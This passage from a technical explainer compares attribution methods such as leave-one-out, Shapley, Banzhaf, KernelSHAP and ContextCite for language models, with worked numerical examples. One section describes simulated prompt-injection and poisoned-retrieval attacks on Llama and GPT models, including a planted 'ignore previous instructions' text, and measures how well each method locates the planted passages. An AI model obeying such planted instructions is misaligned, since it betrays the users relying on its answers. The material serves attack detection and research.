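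Dimension 31 dominated almost every task. When they removed it and retrained the networks, dimension 26 became dominant. Importance spread over most of the other dimensions only after they removed both and retrained again. The table gives results for four of the tasks. The first three columns show accuracy, and the last shows the error in predicting word frequency, where lower is better.

| Training | Part of speech | Names | Sentiment | Frequency (error) |
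|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 50 dimensions | 0.912 | 0.954 | 0.857 | 0.349 |
| Without 31 | 0.915 | 0.954 | 0.818 | 0.355 |
| Without 31 and 26 | 0.914 | 0.959 | 0.860 | 0.413 |
| All 50, with dropout | 0.857 | 0.953 | 0.820 | 0.861 |

Removing the two dominant dimensions lowered accuracy by no more than 0.006 on any of the seven classification tasks. Li and colleagues conclude that the networks got enough information from other, redundant dimensions. That holds for classification, but error on the word-frequency task rose by 18%. Both removed dimensions track how common a word is, so the remaining ones could not fully replace them for that task.

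Erasing dimension 31 did a lot of harm in the original networks because they had learned to rely on it. The data contained substitutes, but the networks used them only after retraining. A high leave-one-out score therefore shows that a particular network depends on a unit, though the same information may still be available elsewhere. With the Joker passages, the score drops to 0 because the model can use the other copy without retraining.

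Training can also produce networks that switch to other units more easily. Dropout sets randomly chosen values to zero during training, so the network cannot rely on any one of them. With dropout, the influence of dimensions 31 and 26 fell sharply on most tasks, though they still stood out for word frequency. The scores fell because the network had learned to cope with missing values, much like the models that Hase, Xie and Bansal trained on incomplete sentences. Dropout also made the networks worse at most of the tasks, so the scores with and without dropout come from networks of different quality.

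### Tests with repeated passages and agents

Wang and colleagues give an example of two redundant texts so different that a search for similar wording would not have paired them. The question is when the second season of the television series *Andor* comes out. One text in the prompt gives the release date as April 22, 2025. The other is an instruction, planted by an attacker, to ignore previous instructions and output that date. Either text is enough to produce the answer, so both get a low leave-one-out score.

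They then measured how often this happens in simulated attacks on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In the first set of tests, they inserted the same malicious instruction at five random places in documents that averaged between about 10,600 and 18,400 words, and split each document into passages of 100 words. In the second, they planted five false texts in a database from which a search system retrieved 50 passages. They used each attribution method to pick the five passages most responsible for the wrong answer. The table gives the share of those five that contained planted text.

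| Test | Leave-one-out | Each passage on its own | Shapley values (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in MuSiQue | 0.17 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| Instructions in NarrativeQA | 0.21 | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| Instructions in QMSum | 0.19 | 0.98 | 0.79 |
| False texts in NQ | 0.24 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| False texts in HotpotQA | 0.27 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| False texts in MS-MARCO | 0.34 | 0.75 | 0.71 |

Leave-one-out did better than picking passages at random, which would score about 0.10 in the second set of tests, but it missed most of the planted text. It also did far worse than an equally simple method, shown in the middle column, which gives the model each passage alone and measures the probability of the answer. This method works here because any one of the planted texts can cause the wrong answer on its own.

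Scoring passages alone fails in the opposite situation, when passages have an effect only in combination. Suppose one passage states that Alice is taller than Bob and another that Bob is taller than Charlie. Neither alone shows that Alice is taller than Charlie, so both score low. Wang and colleagues tested this with attacks on GPT-4o-mini in which two planted texts worked only together. Scoring each passage alone found 14% of the planted texts in one type of attack and 36% in the other. Leave-one-out measures a unit's effect with all the other units present, while scoring it alone measures its effect with none of them. TracLLM instead measures a text's effect in different combinations and averages the largest values.

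Leave-one-out's low figures are also partly due to the scoring, since a passage is scored as correct if it contains planted text, whether or not the model depended on that copy. With five copies in place, it may be that no single one was necessary. The test shows that leave-one-out is a poor way to find everything that could have caused an answer.

Two studies from 2026 repeat the duplication test with other kinds of unit. Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, score agents, which are separate instances of a language model working together on a task. In their simplest case, three agents give the same perfect answer, worth 14 points. Any one of them alone earns the full 14, so each has a leave-one-out score of 14 − 14 = 0, while the Shapley value gives each 14/3. When the researchers duplicated every agent in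 a medical question-answering system, the leave-one-out ranking had a correlation of 0.000 with the exact Shapley ranking. This follows almost directly from the set-up, because an agent with an exact duplicate is never necessary.

In one of Jiang and colleagues' cases without duplicates, the exact Shapley values for the three agents were 3, 11 and 0 points, and the leave-one-out scores were 0, 8 and 0. They present this as a case without redundancy, in which leave-one-out misses the value of cooperation. But if the third agent added nothing in any combination, the figures imply that the first agent alone would earn 6 points, the second alone 14, and the two together 14. The second agent would therefore make the first redundant. The leave-one-out scores add up to 8 instead of 14 because they omit the 6 points that either agent could have supplied. Partial overlap is probably more common than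 exact duplication, and it is harder to notice.

Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) score sentences in *Shapley Context Pruning*. Their value function is a small network that estimates how useful a set of sentences is for a question, so the scores describe that network, not the language model that writes the answer. They constructed ten sentences for a question about the latest standard dose of a painkiller and who issued it. Two sentences give the new dose, two name the issuer, and one withdraws the old dose. Six of the ten are shown here.

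| Sentence | Leave-one-out | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| New dose is 8 mg, first statement | 0 | 0.7 |
| New dose is 8 mg, second statement | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Gu Ning issued the change, first statement | 0 | 0.5 |
| Gu Ning issued the change, second statement | −0.1 | 0.5 |
| The old 5 mg rule no longer applies | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Hallway lights save energy after 22:00 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

The sentence about the old rule has no duplicate and keeps its high score under both methods. The four sentences that contain the answer score about the same as the one about hallway lights. This example is more realistic than the last row of the earlier Joker table, but the result is the same: the credit goes to the one part of the evidence that appears only once.

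It is a single example, written to expose the problem. On ordinary data, the same network ranked sentences almost equally well with either method. On HotpotQA, the probability that a relevant sentence ranked above an irrelevant one was 0.779 with leave-one-out and 0.784 with Shapley values. On MS MARCO, it was 0.773 with both. A likely reason for the small difference on HotpotQA is that its source text rarely repeats a fact, as Cho and Lee's count showed.

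### Compensation inside the model

The same difficulty arises when the units are parts of the model. In a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, each layer adds its output to a running total. The model uses the final total to compute a raw score, called a logit, for every possible next token, and a higher logit means a higher probability. Researchers can measure a layer's importance by its *direct effect* or its *total effect*. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output adds to the logit of the predicted token, with everything else held fixed. The total effect, which is the leave-one-out measure for a layer, is the change in that logit when researchers replace the layer's output and let all later layers recompute.

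*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that the total effect was smaller than the direct effect for most layers and prompts. One would expect it to be at least as large, because later layers also lose an input they might need. The researchers gave a 7-billion-parameter model 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and replaced the output of one layer at a time with its output for a different prompt. After they disabled an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more than before, and some of the last layers, which normally lower the leading token's logit, lowered it less.

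The effect was strongest in the middle of the network, where the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. A layer that directly contributed 1.0 would then appear to contribute only 0.3. Earlier researchers had suspected that dropout caused such behaviour, because it trains networks to work with parts missing. But McGrath and colleagues found the effect in a model trained without dropout, so dropout is not necessary for it. It remains unclear why a model would learn to compensate for damage that doesn't occur in normal use.

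Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested smaller parts on ordinary text. They disabled individual attention heads in several families of models and defined self-repair as the part of the expected drop in the correct token's logit that does not occur. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to that logit and disabling it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but the amount varied widely between tokens. Sometimes it was larger than the head's contribution, so disabling the head raised the correct token's logit.

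Some self-repair happens without a substitute taking over. Before a transformer computes its logits, it divides the running total by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually makes the total smaller, so the division enlarges whatever remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling could account for roughly 30% of self-repair. The effect depends on how the head is removed. For one head in a small model, on the tokens where that head mattered most, the total shrank in every case when they replaced the head's output with zeros, but in 91% of cases when they used its output from other text.

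Total effects can also be small because layers partly cancel each other even when none has been removed. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared the directions of the vectors that successive layers add to the running total. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer's vector tended to point partly against the previous layer's. The average cosine similarity was about −0.2, where −1 means opposite directions and 0 means unrelated ones. The pattern was absent early in training and grew stronger as training continued.

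Patrawala and colleagues also intervened on layers and found that the next layer adjusts the strength of its correction depending on its input. Suppose a layer adds 1.0 to the answer's logit and the next layer subtracts 0.3 in response. Disabling the first layer also removes the correction, so the logit falls by only 0.7, even though no other component holds a copy of the information. A low score for a component can therefore reflect a backup, a rescaling or a correction that is no longer needed, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

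### Overdetermination and degrees of responsibility

Philosophers of causation have long discussed cases like the two Joker passages, which they call *overdetermination*. A common test for whether one event caused another is to ask whether the second would have happened without the first. Lawyers call this the but-for test, and leave-one-out applies it to text. The test fails when two gunmen shoot a victim at the same moment and either bullet alone would have been fatal. The victim would have died without the first gunman and also without the second, so by this test neither gunman caused the death.

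In a related case, *preemption*, a second gunman waits and fires only if the first one misses. If the first gunman hits, he alone causes the death, but the but-for test still doesn't count him as a cause. The Hydra effect resembles preemption, because the later layer increases its contribution only when the earlier one is disabled. The Joker example could be either case. The model might combine both passages, or it might use A and rely on A′ only when A is missing. The value function v is identical in both cases, so no score computed from v, including leave-one-out, can distinguish them, and van Dort and Heuss are right here that inputs and outputs are not enough.

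Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a graded alternative to the but-for test in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004). They define an event's degree of responsibility as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the event becomes decisive. In their example, a candidate wins a vote 11 to 0. No single voter is decisive, but each would be if five others had voted the other way, so each has a responsibility of 1/6. If the result is 6 to 5, every voter on the winning side is already decisive and has a responsibility of 1.

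With passages, the other changes are further deletions, and a passage is decisive if removing it would then change the answer.

| Passages in the input | Leave-one-out | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| A, A′ | 0, 0 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Five copies of A | 0 each | 1/5 each |
| A, B | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| A, A′, B | 0, 0, 1 | 1/2, 1/2, 1 |

This measure separates irrelevant passages from redundant ones, because an irrelevant passage never becomes decisive and scores 0. Five planted instructions would each score 1/5 and rank above the rest of the document. The scores still don't sum to the joint effect, as the complementary pair in the fourth row shows, because the measure isn't meant to divide a fixed amount of credit.

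It also has practical drawbacks. It needs a yes-or-no outcome, so someone has to decide how far the probability must fall before the answer counts as changed. Finding k means searching through combinations of deletions, and there are nearly four million ways to choose four passages out of 100. The simple calculation from v also gives A and A′ equal responsibility even if the model read only A. Halpern's wider theory of *actual causality* can distinguish the two, but only with a model of the steps between cause and effect. McGrath and colleagues suggest using that theory to decide whether responsibility belongs to the layer that produced the effect or to the one that would have replaced it.

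### The question leave-one-out answers

Leave-one-out correctly measures how the output changes when one unit is removed and everything else stays. In the Joker prompt, the scores of 0 for A and A′ correctly show that either passage can be deleted without losing the answer, but not that both can. Someone shortening the prompt can safely delete one passage and then recompute the scores, at which point the remaining copy scores 1. Li and colleagues approached the same problem by training a model to search for the smallest set of words whose removal changes the label.

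Liu and colleagues defend leave-one-out as perhaps the simplest and most interpretable measure of importance, and report that its scores are nearly additive in practice. On HotpotQA, the summed scores of a paragraph's sentences had a correlation of 0.97 with the score for removing the whole paragraph. This supports using leave-one-out where facts are rarely repeated. It is weaker evidence for other inputs, because writers seldom state a fact twice in one paragraph, and the comparison would not detect a copy in a different paragraph. A correlation can also be high even if the sums are consistently too small.

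High scores therefore deserve more trust than low ones. A large fall in the answer's probability is good evidence that the model needs the unit, unless the shortened input is so strange that this alone lowers the probability. A score near 0 shows only that the model can do without the unit while the others remain. If a document contains five planted instructions, low scores correctly indicate that deleting just one would not stop the attack, but they do not show an investigator which five passages to delete.

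## How SHAP and related methods average over many removals

An input with n units has 2ⁿ possible sets of kept units, and leave-one-out uses only n + 1 of them. SHAP, LIME and ContextCite also remove several units at once, so a unit's score reflects what it adds in many different contexts. These three methods differ mainly in which sets they use and how much weight they give each set.

### The Shapley value

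SHAP estimates the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in the early 1950s as a way to divide a group's earnings among its members. For text, the members are the units, and v(S) is what the units in S earn without the others. The score of unit i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S that does not contain i, including the empty set. |S| is the number of units in S, and the exclamation mark means factorial (3! = 3 × 2 × 1 = 6). The second bracket is the *marginal contribution* of i to S, which is the change in output when i is added to S, and the first bracket is its weight.

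An equivalent formula makes the weight easier to understand. Suppose the units join the input one at a time, and take the average over all n! orders in which they could do so:

φᵢ = (1/n!) Σ [v(units before i, plus i) − v(units before i)]

The weight in the first formula is the share of orders in which the units in S, and no others, join before i.

For example, suppose a classifier labels "not very good" as negative. These invented values give its probability for that label after each possible removal:

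| Words kept | v(S) | Words kept | v(S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | not, very | 0.80 |
| not | 0.80 | not, good | 0.94 |
| very | 0.50 | very, good | 0.04 |
| good | 0.10 | not, very, good | 0.91 |

Three words can be added in six orders. The order determines only when each word is added, and the classifier always receives the kept words in their original sequence.

| Order of joining | Change from "not" | Change from "very" | Change from "good" |
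|---|---|---|---|
| not, very, good | 0.30 | 0 | 0.11 |
| not, good, very | 0.30 | −0.03 | 0.14 |
| very, not, good | 0.30 | 0 | 0.11 |
| very, good, not | 0.87 | 0 | −0.46 |
| good, not, very | 0.84 | −0.03 | −0.40 |
| good, very, not | 0.87 | −0.06 | −0.40 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.58 | −0.02 | −0.15 |

The first formula gives the same result. For "not", it is 1/3 × 0.30 + 1/6 × 0.30 + 1/6 × 0.84 + 1/3 × 0.87 = 0.58.

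Leave-one-out gives "good" a score of 0.91 − 0.80 = 0.11, while its Shapley value is −0.15. Both are correct, because "good" makes the label "negative" more likely when "not" is present and less likely when "not" is absent. Leave-one-out removes only "good", so it measures the word's effect with "not" present. The Shapley value averages over both cases, so its sign can be the opposite of the word's effect in the full sentence.

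Four properties, or axioms, define the Shapley value, and no other way of scoring has all four:

- *Efficiency*: the scores add up to v(N) − v(nothing), which is 0.91 − 0.50 = 0.41 here. The leave-one-out scores add up to 0.95.
- *Symmetry*: two units get the same score if they add the same amount to every set that contains neither of them.
- *Null player*: a unit that never changes v, whatever else is present, scores 0.
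- *Additivity*: if v is the sum of two value functions, a unit's score is the sum of its scores for the two.

Additivity is useful for generated text because, when the output measure is log-probability, a passage's score for a whole answer is the sum of its scores for each token.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP after noticing that six existing methods, including LIME, all explain a prediction as a sum of one number per feature. They proved that only Shapley values satisfy both efficiency and a property they call consistency. Under consistency, a feature's score must not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much to every set as before.

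These proofs take v as given, so they do not determine how to remove a unit. Lundberg and Lee defined v(S) by conditional filling, but to compute it they assumed the features are independent, which turns it into marginal filling. For text, SHAP by default replaces each removed token with a mask token, or with three dots if the model's tokenizer has no mask token. Most current generative models lack a mask token, and the dots may affect their output in ways unrelated to the missing word.

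### Sampling orders

Twenty units have more than a million subsets, so exact calculation is rarely possible. The orderings formula suggests a simple estimate, known as permutation sampling:

1. Run the model with every unit removed.
2. Draw a random order of the units.
3. Add the units one at a time in that order, running the model after each addition.
4. Credit each unit with the change in output when it joined.
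5. Repeat with new orders and average each unit's credits.

The changes within one order always add up to v(N) − v(nothing), so the estimate satisfies efficiency even after a single order, whether or not it is accurate. If the first two rows of the table were the only orders drawn, "good" would score 0.125 instead of −0.15, but the three scores would still sum to 0.41.

Pairing each order with its reverse helps because a unit that joins early in one joins late in the other. The table contains three such pairs, and each gives "not" a score between 0.57 and 0.585 and "good" a score between −0.16 and −0.145. Pairs won't always agree this closely on larger inputs, but the same principle applies.

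### KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP, the estimator that Lundberg and Lee proposed, replaces orders with a regression. It draws many sets of kept units, runs the model on each, and fits a surrogate model in which every unit adds a fixed amount to the output:

v(S) ≈ φ₀ + the sum of φᵢ over the units in S

Lundberg and Lee proved that the fitted amounts are exactly the Shapley values if the regression uses all sets and gives a set of size s the weight

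(n − 1) / [C(n, s) × s × (n − s)]

where C(n, s) is the number of different sets of that size. For the empty set and the full input, the denominator is 0 and the weight is infinite, so the surrogate has to match v exactly at both ends. This guarantees efficiency.

With three units, the six remaining sets all have a weight of 1/3, and the regression can be solved by hand. For each word, the solution starts with the average of its effect when it is the only word kept and its leave-one-out score. These averages add up to 0.425, which is 0.015 too much, so subtracting 0.005 from each gives the final attributions.

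| Word | Effect on its own | Leave-one-out | Average | After subtracting 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not | 0.30 | 0.87 | 0.585 | 0.58 |
| very | 0 | −0.03 | −0.015 | −0.02 |
| good | −0.40 | 0.11 | −0.145 | −0.15 |

With more units, the weights differ sharply by size. For ten units they are:

| Units kept | Number of sets of each size | Weight of one set | Total weight of that size |
|---|---|---|---|
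| 1 or 9 | 10 | 0.100 | 1.00 |
| 2 or 8 | 45 | 0.013 | 0.56 |
| 3 or 7 | 120 | 0.0036 | 0.43 |
| 4 or 6 | 210 | 0.0018 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.0014 | 0.36 |

A set with one unit counts 70 times as much as a set with five. One reason is that the Shapley formula gives every size of S the same total weight, and there are far fewer sets with one unit than with five. The other is that a unit's effect is easiest to see when it is the only unit kept, which shows what it does alone, or the only one removed, which shows its leave-one-out effect. The output for five kept units mixes the effects of all five.

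Lundberg and Lee found that KernelSHAP needed fewer model runs than sampling feature orders did to reach similar accuracy. The sampling method in their comparison estimated each feature's attribution separately, whereas every model run in KernelSHAP contributes to the estimates for all features. KernelSHAP still draws sets of features at random, which is why applying it twice to the same Yelp review could give different results.

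### PartitionExplainer and Owen values

The SHAP software usually applies neither of these estimators to text. In the official example *Positive vs. Negative Sentiment Classification*, it automatically uses PartitionExplainer, which arranges the tokens in a tree and divides credit from the top down.

SHAP's official documentation describes the tree for text only as a clustering of the tokens in a string. A programmer's notes in Chinese, *shap 中 PartitionExplainer 原理解读与官方demo的调试笔记*, trace how versions 0.39 and 0.40 built it for the sentence "What a great movie! if you have no taste." The code starts with single tokens and repeatedly merges the neighbouring groups with the highest merge score. It joined "great" to "movie" and "have" to "no", then added "taste" to "have no". Each punctuation mark joined its clause only after the clause's words had merged, and the two clauses merged near the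 end. Because only neighbours can merge, two sentences that state the same fact at opposite ends of a prompt would stay in separate branches until near the top of the tree.

To divide credit between two branches, the algorithm measures each branch's effect with the other one masked and with it present, then averages the two. The notes record the model's outputs for the two clauses, so it is possible to follow the calculation:

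| Text left unmasked | Probability of positive | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Neither clause | 0.334 | −0.69 |
| What a great movie! | 0.99979 | 8.45 |
| if you have no taste. | 0.046 | −3.03 |
| Both clauses | 0.99985 | 8.78 |

The first clause raises the log-odds by 9.14 on its own and by 11.81 when the second clause is present, so its Shapley value is the average, 10.47. The second clause lowers them by 2.34 on its own but raises them by 0.33 when the first is present, so its value is −1.00. The classifier evidently did not detect the sarcasm, which readers can recognize only by reading both clauses together.

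The same calculation then divides each clause's credit between its own branches, once with the other clause masked and once with it present. The code in SHAP's *_partition.py* works on the branches with the largest effects first and stops after 500 model evaluations by default. It then spreads any credit it has not yet divided within a group evenly over that group's tokens. In the traced run, "great" and "movie" both scored 3.89, and all six tokens of the second clause scored −0.17. The calculation supports only a combined score of 7.79 for "great" and "movie", so their equal scores don't show that the two words are equally positive.

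If the algorithm runs to the end, it gives *Owen values*, which, unlike Shapley values, average only over orders in which the members of each group join one after another. If the tree groups "very" with "good" in the earlier example, this rules out the two orders in which "not" joins between them. The average over the other four is 0.585 for "not", −0.0225 for "very" and −0.1525 for "good". A different tree would give slightly different scores.

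When features are grouped, a group's total credit does not depend on how the model responds when only part of the group is present. SHAP's documentation recommends grouping for tightly dependent features. Grouping also limits the influence of strange fragments of text. But the benefit depends on the tree that defines the groups, and a tree based on neighbouring tokens may not match the dependencies in the model.

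*Open-Source Reproduction and Explainability Analysis of Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Yalavarthi, 2026) uses PartitionExplainer to study a model that judges whether a retrieved document is relevant to a question. For a question about Henry Feilden's occupation, "Henry" scored 0.150 when the document was the article about him and −0.280 when it was about mitochondria. Yalavarthi concludes that the model mainly matches names. The scores suggest this, but they come from nine examples. Putting the right name in an irrelevant document would test it directly.

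### LIME and ContextCite

LIME (2016) also fits a linear surrogate model to random removals. It gives more weight to inputs close to the original, on the assumption that a simple model only needs to be accurate nearby, and adds a penalty that keeps the surrogate simple. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's rule-of-thumb weights do not give Shapley values, so the scores can violate efficiency, consistency or both.

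ContextCite adapts the idea to generated answers. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe it as roughly LIME with equal weight for every mask, where a mask is a list of which sentences to keep and which to remove. The algorithm has five steps:

1. Split the context into sentences.
2. Draw a mask by keeping each sentence with probability 1/2, and delete the rest.
3. Run the model on the shortened context and the question, and record the probability p of the original response.
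4. Convert p to log-odds and repeat steps 2 to 4 for each further mask.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the log-odds from the masks, and use its weights as the attribution scores.

The fit uses LASSO, a form of regression that minimizes the squared prediction error plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values. The penalty sets many weights to exactly 0. The penalty is necessary because there are often fewer masks than sentences. In one example, ContextCite used 32 masks to explain Llama-3-8B's answer to a question about the weather in Antarctica, which drew on a context of 98 sentences. Ordinary regression cannot determine 98 weights from 32 measurements, since infinitely many combinations of weights would fit them perfectly.

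LASSO can succeed if only a few sentences matter, as in the Antarctica example, where two did. The measured log-odds fell into four clusters, depending on whether the mask kept both sentences, only the first, only the second, or neither. Removing both had about the same effect as the sum of removing each alone, so a linear model was accurate. In theory, the number of masks needed grows in proportion to k log(d), where d is the number of sentences and k is the number that matter. With k fixed, ten times as many sentences would require only about 50% more masks.

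Cohen-Wang and colleagues checked that k is usually small by counting the sentences whose removal at least halved or doubled the probability of a statement. But they removed the sentences one at a time, so the count would miss redundant ones. They also expect the linear model to fail when many sentences contain the same information.

The ContextCite paper compares its method with others on Wikipedia questions, questions that combine several documents, and news summaries, using Llama-3-8B and the smaller Phi-3-mini. The tests measured how much removing the highest-scoring sentences lowered the response's probability, and how well the scores predicted the effects of random removals. With 32 masks, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, which needs a run for every sentence. ContextCite can beat leave-one-out only when the test removes several sentences, because leave-one-out directly measures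 the effect of removing each one.

Average attention weights performed almost as well as ContextCite with Llama-3-8B but did poorly with Phi-3-mini, so an attention score that works for one model may not work for another. ContextCite gave planted malicious instructions the highest score in the context more than 95% of the time. These tests planted a single instruction, whereas Wang and colleagues used five copies against leave-one-out.

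When Cohen-Wang and colleagues fitted the surrogate with KernelSHAP's weights instead of equal weights, it was worse at finding influential sentences, especially with few masks. This does not show that Shapley values themselves are worse, because both versions used LASSO and neither had enough masks to calculate exact values.

ContextCite predicted the effects of removals less accurately when the units were single words. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that a statement may depend on many words at once, or that words interact more strongly than sentences do. The words "not" and "good," for example, interact strongly. Attribution can also fail when one part of a response follows from another. If the model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old," ContextCite may find no source for the second sentence, because the first stays in place when sources are removed and is enough to work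 out the age.

### Equal weights and Banzhaf values

A linear fit to uniformly drawn masks gives a well-known quantity if there is no penalty. When all masks are equally likely, whether one unit is present says nothing about which others are. The fitted weight of unit i is then the average of v over all sets that contain i, minus the average over all sets that do not. Every set that contains i has a counterpart that is identical except for i, so the difference is

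βᵢ = (1/2ⁿ⁻¹) Σ [v(S with i) − v(S)]

This is the Banzhaf value, the average marginal contribution with every set weighted equally. A fit to a random sample of masks only approximates it. For "good", the four marginal contributions are −0.40, −0.46, 0.14 and 0.11, which average −0.1525.

| Method | not | very | good | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.87 | −0.03 | 0.11 | 0.95 |
| Shapley value | 0.58 | −0.02 | −0.15 | 0.41 |
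| Owen value, with "very good" grouped | 0.585 | −0.0225 | −0.1525 | 0.41 |
| Banzhaf value | 0.5775 | −0.0225 | −0.1525 | 0.4025 |
| Banzhaf value in log-odds | 3.30 | −0.35 | −0.77 | 2.18 |

Banzhaf values need not satisfy efficiency. Here their sum is close to 0.41, but the fitted surrogate predicts a probability of only 0.775 for the full sentence, while the classifier gives 0.91. KernelSHAP forces its surrogate to match the classifier on the full sentence, which makes its errors larger on other inputs.

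Shapley and Banzhaf values can differ much more for long inputs. Shapley values give equal weight to each size of S, while Banzhaf values give equal weight to each set. Most sets contain about half the units. With 98 sentences, about 95% of random masks keep between 40 and 58 of them. Banzhaf values therefore contain almost no information about what a sentence does alone or when nearly all the others are present.

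ContextCite's scores are related to the Banzhaf values in the last row of the table, but LASSO changes them. If every possible mask were included, the penalty would move each Banzhaf value towards 0 by the same amount and set the smallest ones to exactly 0. With only 32 masks, two sentences may also happen to appear in nearly the same masks, and the fit may then assign one sentence's effect to the other.

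### Newer versions for language models

Some recent methods avoid random sampling by choosing a value function that is easier to work with. *TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) scores individual context tokens for each token of the response. It stores a vector for the text before each context token, then finds the stored vectors most similar to the vector for the question and the response so far. A weighted vote among the tokens that followed those passages predicts the next token, with closer matches counting more. The value v(S) is 1 if the vote among the tokens in S selects the token that the model wrote, and 0 otherwise.

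The simple voting rule makes it possible to compute exact Shapley values without trying every set. Xiao and colleagues report accuracy gains of 11–23% over earlier methods on two tests of matching response tokens to their sources. But the language model never runs on a shortened prompt, so the scores are exact only for the vote. They show where the context contains similar text followed by the same token, which is closer to corroborative attribution than to a test of what the model used.

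Other researchers keep the Shapley value but train a second network to predict it. FastSHAP trains such a network on KernelSHAP's regression problem across many inputs, so that it can explain a new input in a single pass. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to models that take both text and images as input. Such a model may answer that a banana is yellow because bananas usually are, even if the image shows otherwise. The paper's v(S) measures how much closer the units in S bring the model's answer probabilities to those it would give from the text alone. A positive score means that a word or part of the image moves the model towards its text-only answer.

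Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues' explainer, Seq2SHAP, was 187 times faster than KernelSHAP, with little loss of accuracy. Its training data are noisy because they are KernelSHAP estimates computed from a limited number of sampled sets. The trained network gives the same scores each time it runs on the same input, so you can't find its errors by repeating a run. Checking for them requires running the original model on new removals.

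## How credit is divided among repeated inputs

Leave-one-out gives each of two identical passages a score of 0 because the other copy is still present. The Shapley and Banzhaf values also use sets in which the other copy is missing, so each copy gets some credit. The amount depends on the method, the number of copies and what else is in the input.

### Equal shares

Suppose a prompt contains k copies of passage A, and any one of them is enough for the model to name Heath Ledger. If the passages are added to the input in a random order, the first copy raises v from 0 to 1 and the later copies add nothing. Each copy comes first in 1/k of the orders, so its Shapley value is 1/k. Irrelevant passages don't change this value, since they don't affect which copy comes first.

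The Banzhaf value falls much faster as the number of copies, k, grows. It weights all sets of the other units equally, and a copy changes the output only when the other k − 1 copies are all missing. This is true of one in every 2ᵏ⁻¹ sets, so each copy scores 1/2ᵏ⁻¹.

| Copies of A | Leave-one-out, each | Shapley, each | Shapley, total | Banzhaf, each | Banzhaf, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
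| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.333 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.0625 | 0.3125 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.002 | 0.02 |

Five copies have a Banzhaf value of 1/16 each and 5/16 in total, although removing all five would still lower v by 1.

These figures assume that a second copy adds nothing. In the earlier saturation example, each copy adds 4 to the log-odds, so its Shapley value in log-odds is 4 whether there is one copy or two. In probability, its Shapley value falls from 0.76 with one copy to 0.44 with two. In the earlier example where only the stronger of two copies counts (4 for A and 3 for A′), the Shapley values are 2.5 for A and 1.5 for A′, and the leave-one-out scores are 1 and 0.

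The equal split also appears in a proposal for paying news publishers when AI systems use their reporting. *Paying for Information, Not for Clicks* (Mobius, Braghieri and colleagues, 2026) breaks articles into single facts and comments, called blocks, and records which publishers carried each one. Under one of its payment rules, every block cited in an answer has the same value, and the publishers that carried it share that value equally.

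They prove that these payments are Shapley values if a group of publishers is worth the share of the cited blocks it can supply. The proof takes one block at a time. Publishers that didn't carry the block add nothing, so they get 0. Those that did are interchangeable, so symmetry gives them equal shares, and efficiency makes the shares add up to the block's full value. Additivity then allows summing the payments for different blocks. The same argument applies to a prompt if each fact adds a fixed amount to v and extra copies add nothing.

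### How a copy can reverse a ranking

Equal division can rank an important fact below a less important one. Suppose passage A raises the probability of the answer by 0.6 and an unrelated passage B raises it by 0.4, whatever else is present. If someone duplicates A, each copy scores 0.3 and B, still at 0.4, ranks first, even though the model depends on the fact in A as much as before. With a third copy, each copy's Shapley value falls to 0.2 and its Banzhaf value to 0.15.

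Keeping only the highest-scoring passage would keep B and lose the larger effect. Copies can also displace other information. If A were worth 0.8 and B 0.2, two copies of A would score 0.4 each. Keeping the top two passages would keep both copies and drop B, leaving v at 0.8 instead of 1.

Mobius and colleagues found a similar effect in answers to 1,974 search queries about the war between the United States and Iran. On average, 35.1 publishers had carried each cited news fact, but only 5.6 had carried each cited comment. Under the equal split, established outlets with large newsgathering operations received 37.95% of the value of the facts and 47.66% of the value of the comments. One of these outlets ranked third among all publishers when the full value of each block went to whoever published it first, but 29th under the equal split, because many others had repeated the facts it reported.

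Those figures include every publisher in the collection. Perturbation methods test only the passages in the prompt, which may include far fewer copies. When Mobius and colleagues counted only the articles retrieved for each query, the average number of publishers per cited block fell from 22.4 to 1.23, and their payment rules gave almost the same results.

### What repetition does to the group's total

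In the example with values of 0.6 and 0.4, the copies of A always share a total of 0.6 because the effects of A and B are additive. In other cases, duplicating A changes the total for its copies.

Suppose a different source, C, also names Ledger. If the input has one copy of A, A and C each get 1/2. With k copies of A, there are k + 1 interchangeable passages, so the copies together get k/(k + 1) and C gets 1/(k + 1).

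The opposite happens with the birthplace question, which requires both A and B. Adding B completes the answer unless B comes before all k copies of A, so B gets k/(k + 1) and the copies together get 1/(k + 1). With five copies, B scores 5/6 and each copy scores 1/30.

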